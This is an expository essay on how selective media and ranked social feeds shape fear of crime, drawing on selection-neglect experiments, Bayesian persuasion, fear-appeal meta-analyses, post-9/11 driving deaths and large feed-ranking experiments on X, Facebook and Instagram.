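*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this in a laboratory in Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added enough numbers from the other side to make three. It hid the rest. Participants knew this rule, had passed a quiz on it, and earned more for accurate estimates.

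In one round, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50, which average 110. A participant who saw 150 first and guessed "above" would then see the other 150 and the two 110s. These four numbers average 130. The two missing numbers must be below 100, so the best guess for each is 70, and (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. A comparison group saw the same four numbers with the two 70s filled in, and its average estimate was just under 110. Participants who had to think of the missing numbers themselves gave an average estimate of about 119, nearly halfway from 110 to 130.

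Enke put the answers on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. The group with missing numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the comparison group, depending on the method of analysis. Few people consistently made half the correction. Across the main version of the experiment and two variants, about 60% of participants most often either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them.

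Almost 80% of participants could work out the average of the missing kind of number when Enke asked them directly, so the arithmetic was not the main difficulty. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average score from 0.50 to 0.30. People who had done six rounds and learned the right answer to each still made the same mistake afterwards. Participants also neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the missing number was always 70 and so just as easy to fill in. Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing numbers, and that being busy with the visible ones makes this more likely.

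As in a personalised feed, what people saw in the experiment depended on what they already believed. The task was much easier than interpreting a feed, because participants knew the rule and how many numbers were missing. But they spent less than a minute on each round on average, and nobody's safety depended on the answer. People might think harder about a danger that matters to them.

People make the same mistake when they learn from each other. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from other people's results. The neglect was more harmful when those other people were more sophisticated. This makes sense because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the results others see look better than those of a typical project.

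### How far a feed can move an estimate

Suppose every post in Denise's feed is true. In her part of the city, 10,000 things happen that someone could post about, and 100 of them (1%) are violent. Her feed shows her 1% of the non-violent events, or 99 posts. It is 20 times as likely to show a violent event, so it shows her 20% of those, or 20 posts. Violent events therefore make up 20 of the 119 posts she sees, or about 17%.

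Her estimate depends on how strongly she thinks the feed favours violence. If she takes the feed as a fair sample, she will believe that 17% of local events are violent. If she knows that violent events are 20 times as likely to appear, she can divide the 20 violent posts by 20, which leaves 1 for every 99 others, and recover the true figure of 1%.

| How many times as readily she thinks the feed shows violent events | Violent events per 99 others, after her correction | Share of events she believes are violent |
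|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fair sample) | 20 | 17% |
| 5 | 4 | 4% |
| 20 (correct) | 1 | 1% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, here the number of violent events for each non-violent one:

believed odds = true odds × (real factor ÷ assumed factor)

The real factor is how many times as likely the feed is to show a violent event as any other event, and the assumed factor is the viewer's guess at that number. A viewer who knows the real factor can correct for the slant, but one who overestimates it will think the world is safer than it is, as in the last row of the table. Shrum's reminders presumably raised people's assumed factor above 1, but gave them no information about what it should be.

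The same error inflates estimates of rare events by a larger proportion. If the real factor is 20 and Denise assumes it is 5, she will estimate a true share of 1% at almost 4%. If half of all events were violent, she would estimate 80%.

These figures concern Denise's belief about the share of events in her area that are violent. To estimate her own risk, she would also need to know how many events there were and how many people live nearby.

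Researchers can sometimes estimate this factor in a real case. Stanford HAI's *How Social Media Shapes Our Perceptions About Crime* (2023) describes a study by three law professors of 11 million Facebook posts by US police agencies. On average, Black people were 20% of those arrested but 32% of the suspects in posts that mentioned race, which multiplies the odds that a suspect is Black by a factor of about 1.9. The researchers then estimated what audiences saw, allowing for sharing and for posts from neighbouring areas. By that estimate, Black people's share of suspects was 25 percentage points above their 18% share of local arrests, a factor of about 3.4. The agencies' choices produced part of the slant, and the way posts spread added to it. The second figure is rougher because the researchers could not see who viewed which posts.

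### What a rational viewer would believe

Economists have worked out how much someone who controls the evidence can influence a person who makes none of these mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

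The judge never convicts if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the investigation points to guilt, the judge correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50% and convicts. When it doesn't, she knows the defendant is innocent. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

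The judge's beliefs are still right on average. She thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty in 60 of every 100 cases and 0% likely in the other 40, which averages to 30%, her starting belief. Average beliefs must match the starting belief for anyone who reasons correctly and knows how the evidence was produced. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so the prosecutor could produce any spread of beliefs that averages 30%.

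An app could do the same to Denise. Suppose there is trouble near the depot on 10 nights out of 100, and she takes a taxi whenever she thinks the chance of trouble is at least 20%. With no alerts, she always walks. With alerts on only the 10 bad nights, she takes 10 taxis. An app that earns money from taxi bookings could send alerts on all 10 bad nights and on 40 quiet ones, when the worst thing to report is a stranger trying a gate. An alert then means a 20% chance of trouble, so Denise takes 50 taxis even though she knows exactly how the app chooses its alerts. The app gains because her decision has a threshold. She feels safer than usual on nights without an alert, but this loses the app no bookings, since she would have walked on those nights anyway if there were no alerts.

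A rational viewer who knows how a system chooses items can't be misled on average, though the system can still influence what she does. Her beliefs are protected only if she is both rational and aware of how the items are chosen. Many of Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose the numbers and still ignored the missing ones. Users of a personalised feed usually don't know how it chooses items.

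### Why a personal feed is harder to correct for

Denise can't work out the real factor without knowing what the feed left out. In the example, she sees 119 posts and none of the other 9,881 events. A feed with a factor of 20 in a quiet area can look exactly like an unslanted feed in a violent one.

The factor can also change without any change in the city. Suppose Denise has learned to correct for a factor of 20, and it then rises to 40. Violent events now fill 29% of her feed. After her usual correction, she concludes that 2% of local events are violent, so violence seems to her to have doubled. The factor could have risen because of new ranking weights or her own behaviour. If her worry about her back door leads the recommender to show her more break-ins, she could easily mistake the increase for a change on her street.

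Finally, the factor differs between neighbours. Suppose the man next door has a feed with a factor of 5, and both of them correct for 5. He arrives at the true figure of 1% and she arrives at 4%, although both read true reports about the same streets. One researcher can use back issues to measure a newspaper's slant for all its readers, much as Gerbner's team did for television, but the slant of a personal feed has to be measured separately for each user.

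Comparing feeds would show Denise and her neighbour that at least one of them isn't seeing a fair sample. They still wouldn't know which feed was closer to the truth, and if both feeds overrepresent violence, the average of their estimates would still be too high. They also might not revise their views. In an earlier version of his experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two other people who had received the same information, and most kept their own answer.

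## What fear does to behaviour and to further viewing

Suppose Denise's feed has convinced her that break-ins on her street are more common than they are. She might fit a second lock, decide she can do nothing about burglars and stop reading the posts, or read more of them than before. Researchers have studied how frightened people act since the 1950s, because health and safety campaigns often try to scare people into changing their habits. Research on what frightened people go on to read and watch is newer, and its results are harder to reconcile.

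### Judging the threat, then the remedy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people do. The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, is one of the most widely used accounts of how people respond to such messages. The model has two steps.

People first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they pay no more attention to the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear leads them to judge whether they can cope. They consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

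People who see a serious threat try to deal with the danger if they also see a workable remedy, a response Witte called danger control. If they see no workable remedy, they try to get rid of the fear instead. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, describes this response, fear control, as a way of resisting the message. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the forms that avoidance took in a 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach: people forgot the message, lost interest in the topic, or played down the threat.

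Suppose Denise rents her flat and her landlord ignores her requests for a better lock. She thinks a better lock would keep burglars out (high response efficacy), but she can't get one (low self-efficacy). According to the model, she may tell herself that burglars never bother with flats like hers. A survey taken that week could record her as unworried, even though the posts had frightened her.

### The dispute over fear appeals

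*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of whether fear appeals work. It pools experiments from 127 papers, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. More than half of the samples consisted of university students.

On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended. If responses follow the usual bell curve, about 61% of the people who got the frightening message would be further in that direction than the typical person who did not. An effect of 0.29 is equivalent to a correlation of about .14, slightly larger than the average of .107 between television viewing and beliefs, although a message written to persuade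 ought to have more effect than ordinary programmes. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30.

Messages that assured people they could carry out the recommended action, or that it would work, had about twice the effect of messages without that assurance (0.43 against 0.21). In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

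The Dutch health psychologists Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) read the evidence very differently. They argue that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances", and that people who doubt they can cope react defensively. One reply to them, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), identifies two main grounds for their view. The first is that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working unless people are very confident that they can make the recommended change. The second is that smokers, a common target of such campaigns, have little confidence that they can quit.

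Their position draws on *Threatening communication*, a 2013 meta-analysis by three of the same researchers, Peters, Ruiter and Kok. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Just six studies qualified, and in these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

The two meta-analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without an efficacy statement, but a message without one can still reach people who already know what to do. For example, someone who has a spare lock doesn't need a burglary warning to include advice. Their 0.21 is therefore an average over people with high and low efficacy, and the message could have done nothing for some of them or made things worse. Peters and colleagues tested the interaction more directly, but six studies are too few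 to establish a general rule.

Evidence on behaviour is also scarce in some fields. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. It is reasonably safe to say that a threat works better with a remedy attached. Researchers still dispute how much a threat does without one, which is the question that matters most for a feed.

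### Alarming reports that come without advice

A fear appeal combines a threat and a recommended action in one message, but a post about a break-in usually contains only the threat. The closest comparison in the meta-analysis is the 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement, but even those messages were designed to move people in a particular direction, and the researchers could measure whether they succeeded. After a run of crime posts, Denise has to think of an action herself. She might buy a lock, take taxis, get a dog, or give up her evening class. Some of these would reduce her risk, but others could leave her worse off than a burglary would.

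Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect on things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, as on things they must keep doing, such as exercising (0.43 against 0.21). If this carries over to feeds, a week of alarming posts is more likely to make Denise buy a lock than take a longer, better-lit route home every night. But an experiment with one leaflet or film is a poor guide to the effect of several hundred posts over a year.

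Benjamin's New York trial did not find that alerts made people feel significantly more able to cope, though they could in principle, because knowing about a danger is the first step in avoiding it. A chatbot's answer about the walk home is closer to a fear appeal, because Denise has asked it what to do.

### Road deaths after September 11

The best-known case of fear changing behaviour on a large scale followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Americans who were afraid to fly drove instead. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated how many of them died on the roads as a result. He points out that driving about 12 miles carries the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

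After the September 11 attacks, people flew less and drove more. Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Before the attacks, traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry many long journeys, was about 1% higher than in the previous year. In the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2% higher. The increase then shrank, and it had disappeared a year after the attacks.

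Fatal crashes followed the same pattern, exceeding the 1996–2000 average in each of the 12 months from October 2001. After allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001, Gigerenzer calculated that there were 1,505 extra fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per crash, this comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

These people saw a serious threat, and they had what Witte calls efficacy, because most had a car and believed driving would protect them. Her model depends on that belief, whether or not it is correct. In this case it was wrong, because driving was more dangerous than what they feared.

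The size of the effect is in dispute. Gigerenzer first estimated 353 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, as Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reported. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* objected that his design could not test his hypothesis and might involve the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures show that Americans flew less, drove more and died in more crashes, but not that the people who died had given up a flight. Gigerenzer himself cautioned that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

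Some people may also have switched to driving without being afraid, because new security checks made flying slower and more annoying. Stress may also have made people drive worse. Deaths per mile driven rose by 4.2% in the last three months of 2001, after falling in the same months of the previous two years, so extra mileage cannot explain all the extra deaths. Su and colleagues (2009) found the rise in deaths only in the Northeast, near New York, which would fit the stress explanation, though state-by-state figures also show large increases in parts of the Midwest.

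Economists who controlled for more factors, including time trends, weather and road conditions, estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total. Gigerenzer's figures for October to December work out at about 112 a month, so their monthly estimate is nearly three times his for roughly the same period. The switch from planes to cars is better established than the death toll. Driving increased most in states with more miles of major highway per person, and deaths rose more among people driving outside their home state than among those driving within it.

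Fear did not have this result everywhere. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests several reasons, including Spain's better public transport, weaker car culture and long experience of terrorism. What frightened people do evidently depends a great deal on their alternatives. Denise will stop walking home only if she can afford the taxi or get a lift.

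### Distress and viewing after two attacks

Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, followed a national sample of Americans for three years to find out whether distress leads people to watch more coverage of such events. They ran the first survey two to four weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, and two more about six months and two years after it. The fourth began in June 2016, five days after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. They analysed the 4,165 people who answered at least two of the four surveys.

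People who spent more time on coverage of the bombing had more post-traumatic symptoms six months later (a correlation of .33). Those with more symptoms worried more about future terrorism, violence and other disasters two years after the bombing (.44). Those who worried more then spent more time on coverage of the Orlando shooting (.23) and had more symptoms of acute stress after it (.48). The links remained in a model that adjusted for age, income, education, earlier mental health diagnoses and past experience of violence.

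Thompson and colleagues suggest that anxious people turn to the news to reduce their uncertainty. After an attack, they want to know whether the attacker is dead and whether another could happen where they live. They learn some of this from the coverage, but they also see graphic images, which make them more anxious. Denise might open the neighbourhood app to see whether anyone has caught the prowler and find three new posts about stolen cars.

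The surveys cover one turn of this cycle, from viewing coverage of one attack to viewing coverage of the next, and fear seems to explain a fairly small part of the connection. Time spent on bombing coverage and time spent on Orlando coverage had a correlation of .39. If post-traumatic symptoms were the only connection between them, the correlation would be about .10 (.33, the link from bombing coverage to symptoms, multiplied by .29, the link from symptoms to Orlando coverage). Most of the connection must have another source, probably habit, since people who follow one big story closely tend to follow the next.

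The data are also correlational. An undiagnosed anxious temperament could lead someone to watch more coverage and to suffer more after both events. People reported their own viewing, and the average of six hours a day for the bombing is rough because it adds up seven kinds of media that they could use at the same time. The last survey measured exposure to Orlando coverage and acute stress together, so it cannot show which came first.

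Still, *It matters what you see* (2024), by the same research team, reports that six or more hours a day of bombing coverage predicted acute stress better than having been at the site did. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* (2019) found that the emotional tone of reports affected how exposure related to changes in distress and perceived threat. A system that ranks reports could therefore change how viewing affects people without increasing the time they spend on it.

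### Negative words, fear words and clicks

Unlike Thompson and colleagues, who studied rare, shocking events, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) studied everyday clicks in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They used experiments that the website Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Upworthy wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random. The main analysis covers 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and nearly 2.8 million clicks.

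Each additional negative word in a headline of average length, about 15 words, raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would add about three clicks for every 10,000 people.

The researchers then looked at words associated with particular emotions. Fear words reduced clicks, although the researchers had predicted that fear, sadness and anger words would all increase them. The table shows how the odds of a click changed when a headline had one standard deviation more of each kind of word.

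| Kind of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| All negative words | +1.5% |
| All positive words | −0.8% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |

The finding that negativity attracts clicks neither supports nor refutes the claim that fear does, though people often quote it as evidence. The researchers counted words from a list and did not measure how readers felt. A headline like "He was already inside the house" could frighten someone without containing any fear words. The trials also compared different wordings of the same story, so they can't show whether a story about a break-in would attract more clicks than one about a library.

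Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for private clicking. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found that people share negative articles more, though the size of the effect varied by news site and platform. This matters for a feed like X's, which gives a reply far more weight than a like. A post about a prowler could get few clicks and still rank highly because neighbours reply to it.

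Even the general effect of negative language may be limited to certain sites. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (2025) found effects of both negative language and references to group identity in randomised trials of 43,932 headlines. But *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* (2026) found no average effect of negative language in more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms, with large differences between platforms. The researchers also ran five experiments with 8,369 people to find out why. Readers who wanted credible information tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them and engaged less, though it could add to the appeal for readers who wanted to enjoy themselves.

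This evidence is much broader than the Upworthy trials, which came from a single website known for clickbait. It also suggests that a lurid headline may put Denise off when she wants to know whether her walk home is safe, but that she may tap on the same headline when she is bored on her break.

### Stable differences between readers

The average across many readers could be zero even if some seek out bad news and others avoid it. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, looked for such differences among roughly 25,000 users of SmartNews, a news app, over six months. Their data included every story that appeared in each person's feed and whether the person opened it. This is an advantage because most reading records leave out stories that people saw but didn't open.

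Noh and Soroka found lasting differences in how strongly individuals favoured negative stories. The personalised feeds showed more bad news to people with a stronger taste for it. They point out that if this taste is mainly a stable trait, online news might cater to it without changing it. If it depends partly on circumstances, the feed could also alter what people choose later.

The average effect of negativity matters less for a personalised system than for a newspaper. If alarming stories attract one reader in five and repel the rest, a newspaper that prints more of them will lose readers, but a feed can show them only to the readers they attract. The SmartNews study concerns negative stories in general, though, and some negative stories, such as one about a bankrupt football club, aren't frightening.

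### People who avoid the news

Many people turn away from upsetting news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 40% of respondents said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason was its effect on their mood, and a fifth of the avoiders said they could do nothing with the information. Benjamin Toff and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2022, cited by Noh and Soroka) interviewed British people who rarely followed the news and found that they expected it to make them anxious and didn't expect to learn anything useful.

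This is close to what Witte's model predicts for people who see a serious threat and no remedy. The evidence is weaker than that from the headline experiments, because it relies on people's descriptions of their own habits and motives, and many who say they avoid the news still see a good deal of it. Repetition, distrust and boredom with politics also lead people to avoid the news, so fear can't be the only cause of the increase.

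Thompson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more distressed people spending more time on coverage. Their measure of post-traumatic symptoms included avoidance, yet people who scored higher on it went on to watch more. The timing may explain this. In the days after an attack, the facts are still coming in and each update might answer a worried person's question, whereas a tenth report on a distant war seldom does. On this account, fear makes people follow the news more while they expect the next report to reduce their uncertainty or give them something to do, and drives them away once they stop expecting that. No one seems to have tested this directly by following the same frightened people from the first week of a story until they tire of it months later.

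People can also turn away from the news without leaving the app, whereas a newspaper loses a reader who gives up on it. If Denise tires of break-ins on TikTok, she can swipe to a cooking video, and the recommender will learn to show her more cooking. The neighbourhood app has less other material to show her, so the company that runs it is at greater risk of losing her.

A small increase in the number of people who leave can cancel out a large increase in use. Suppose Denise spends 30 minutes a day on the neighbourhood app and has a 2% chance of deleting it each month, so that she keeps it for 50 months on average. More alarming posts then raise her use by 20%, to 36 minutes a day. If they also raise her monthly chance of deleting the app to 2.4%, she will keep it for about 42 months on average, and the company gains nothing overall. At 3%, she will keep it for about 33 months, and her total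 time on it falls by a fifth. A one-month test would show nearly all of the extra use but hardly any of the loss from deletions.

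## What ranked feeds do to beliefs about the world

Most research on media and fear is about messages that an editor or a campaigner prepared for many people at once. Italy's six big channels broadcast their crime stories to the whole country, and one viewer switching off didn't change the next day's bulletin. On an app with a ranked feed, Denise and the man next door can each spend an hour without seeing a single post in common, and what each of them does with today's posts affects what they see tomorrow. Researchers have run several large experiments on ranked feeds, but most asked people about politics rather than danger, so they are weaker evidence about Denise's fear of burglars than their size might suggest.

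### From one broadcast to many feeds

A user's own clicks can build up a slant quickly. Imagine that 5% of the posts in Denise's feed are about crime, and that she is twice as likely to engage with a crime post as with any other. A very crude recommender might give each subject the share of next week's feed that it earned of this week's engagement. The odds of a crime post would then follow a simple rule:

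odds next week = odds this week × (her engagement rate with crime posts ÷ her rate with other posts)

The odds double every week, so crime makes up about 10% of her feed after one week, 17% after two and 46% after four. Real recommenders have limits that this one lacks, such as rules that add variety, and Denise would probably get bored. But the share of crime posts can grow even if her interest in them is weak, and even if she doesn't like them. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, an interview study, young people described how engaging with a post out of concern or disagreement, or to support someone, brought them more posts like it.

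Researchers can study this steering without involving any people. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments over 27 weeks and collected more than 280,000 recommendations. They used dummy accounts, which they first fed either Democratic or Republican content. The two kinds of account then received different political content, and the differences were not symmetrical. Because a dummy account has no friends or opinions, its history must explain the recommendations it receives. But it also has no beliefs to change, so an audit like this can't show how the feed affects viewers.

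Feeds can also change so quickly that a study is out of date before it appears in print. The reply weight that X published in August 2026, for example, was less than half the earlier one. Television changed more slowly, so Gerbner's team could analyse one season of drama and expect the next to look much the same.

Mainstreaming, the convergence of heavy viewers on a shared view, seems to need a shared message, but separate feeds could also cause it if ranking tilted them all in the same direction. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's ranking did this in 2023, based on a comparison of the posts people would see with ranking on and off. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The two groups still saw very different feeds,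 so any convergence would be weaker than Gerbner had in mind.

Resonance is the stronger effect a message has when it matches a person's own life. Ranked feeds make resonance harder to measure because they can create the match by learning from what the person lingers on. If worried people see more crime posts because they are worried, crime posts and worry would be correlated even if the posts had no effect. Only an experiment that changes the feed for some people and not others can separate the effect of the posts on worry from the effect of worry on the feed.

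### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran such an experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. X users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and a ranked feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

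About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, and the rest the ranked one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching ranking on and one on switching it off. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
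| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

Every effect in the first column was statistically significant, and none in the second was. The first row is the most relevant here because its issues included crime, along with inflation and immigration. Each person got a score between 0 and 1 for how closely their priorities matched those issues, and switching ranking on raised the average score from 0.378 to 0.425.

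Of the large feed experiments, this one is the most similar to the Italian study, which also asked people about priorities, but the two are still not closely comparable. The score combines several issues, so it could have risen because people became more concerned about inflation but no more concerned about crime. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

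Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a correlation of about .06, roughly half the average in cultivation research. The experiment lasted only seven weeks, whereas cultivation theory is about years of viewing, but random assignment makes this smaller figure much more likely to reflect a causal effect. Republicans and independents seem to account for the effect, while Democrats' views barely moved. Switching ranking on or off didn't affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

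The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that hundreds of participants would see on each feed. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the ranked one. Posts from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%, and those from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. In Italy, less news and more entertainment went with less concern about crime. On X, the ranked feed also showed people less from news organisations and more entertainment, but they moved towards prioritising a set of issues that included crime. Activist posts may explain the difference, since they can alarm people about crime or immigration without news coverage, but the experiment didn't vary them separately.

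### Why switching ranking off had no visible effect

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that removing ranking doesn't reverse its effect on people's opinions, because people keep following the accounts it introduced them to and so still see their posts. At the end of the study, they checked what participants' chronological feeds contained. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had not.

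The same could happen with posts about danger. A ranked feed might introduce Denise to three accounts that post police radio traffic from Columbus. If she follows them and then switches to a chronological feed, she will see everything they post, perhaps including items the ranking used to leave out.

The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it. Opinions might also last longer than seven weeks, whatever people see afterwards.

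The asymmetry is less certain than it looks in the table. The reported result for switching off implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +3.1 points for the priorities score. This rules out a fall of 4.7 points, which would mirror the main estimate, but not a fall of 1 point. The interval for switching on includes a rise of 1 point, so both results are just about compatible with a small effect that is equal in both directions.

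### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram study

An earlier and much larger experiment had found no effect on political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to move a sample of users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

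The switch made people spend substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when ranking is switched off, so their result should be compared with the second column of the table above, where Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect. Neither study found that changing the feed affected hostility between the parties. The effects on X appeared in people who were new to ranking, a group the Meta study did not include. Other experiments have paid people to leave Facebook, which also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that one of these, in 2018, reduced polarisation, as their explanation would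 predict.

On Facebook and Instagram, people saw more politics when ranking was off, but on X they saw more when it was on (50% of posts, against 47%). A result from one platform may therefore not apply to another.

The Meta study's comparison is also disputed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook temporarily changed its ranking after the election, as an emergency measure to limit false claims of voter fraud, so for part of the study the comparison group saw an unusually cautious version of the ranked feed. This matters most for the findings about misinformation, but it also makes the study a weaker guide to the effects of Facebook's ordinary ranking.

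A companion experiment by the same team came closer to measuring beliefs about the world. It removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months. Their political attitudes did not change, but their knowledge of the news became less accurate, according to Princeton SPIA. More of the reshared material came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing it took away more good information than bad.

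### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching ranking on or off changes many things about a feed at once. A more precise method leaves the ranking in place and moves only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, using a browser extension that intercepted people's X feeds and reordered them within about three seconds. *Science* published the study in 2025.

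A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and distrust of other people. Posts with at least four kinds counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. A total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study in the summer of 2024. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. It then pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

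People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the usual feed, ratings rose by 2.1 points when people saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 points when they saw more. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. Anger also moved by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, and sadness by about 4, when people answered questions inside the feed. Neither effect was significant in the final survey, so the emotions probably faded quickly. The researchers asked about anger, sadness, calm and excitement, but not fear.

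The first of these results, that people who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer within a week, can be reconciled with the finding that switching off ranking does nothing. The extension moved down hostile posts from any account, including accounts that people already followed, while a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts. The experiment therefore fits Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, although it measured a different outcome. For Denise, it suggests that demoting alarming posts might do more than switching to a chronological feed.

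Reordering the feed did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than other political posts, which fits poorly with the idea that X promotes hostility because it is profitable.

### Replies and people's own values

X's ranking might still favour provocative posts if the few people who react to them do so in the way the ranking weights most. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for this pattern in the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). Each user filled in a questionnaire about the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include tradition, caring and the security of society. A language model then classified each post by which of these values it expressed.

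The posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of .30 between the ranking of values in the posts and the users' own ranking. Among these posts, X's ranking tended to favour those expressing values that mattered less to the user, with a correlation of −.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−.23) than for Republicans (−.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

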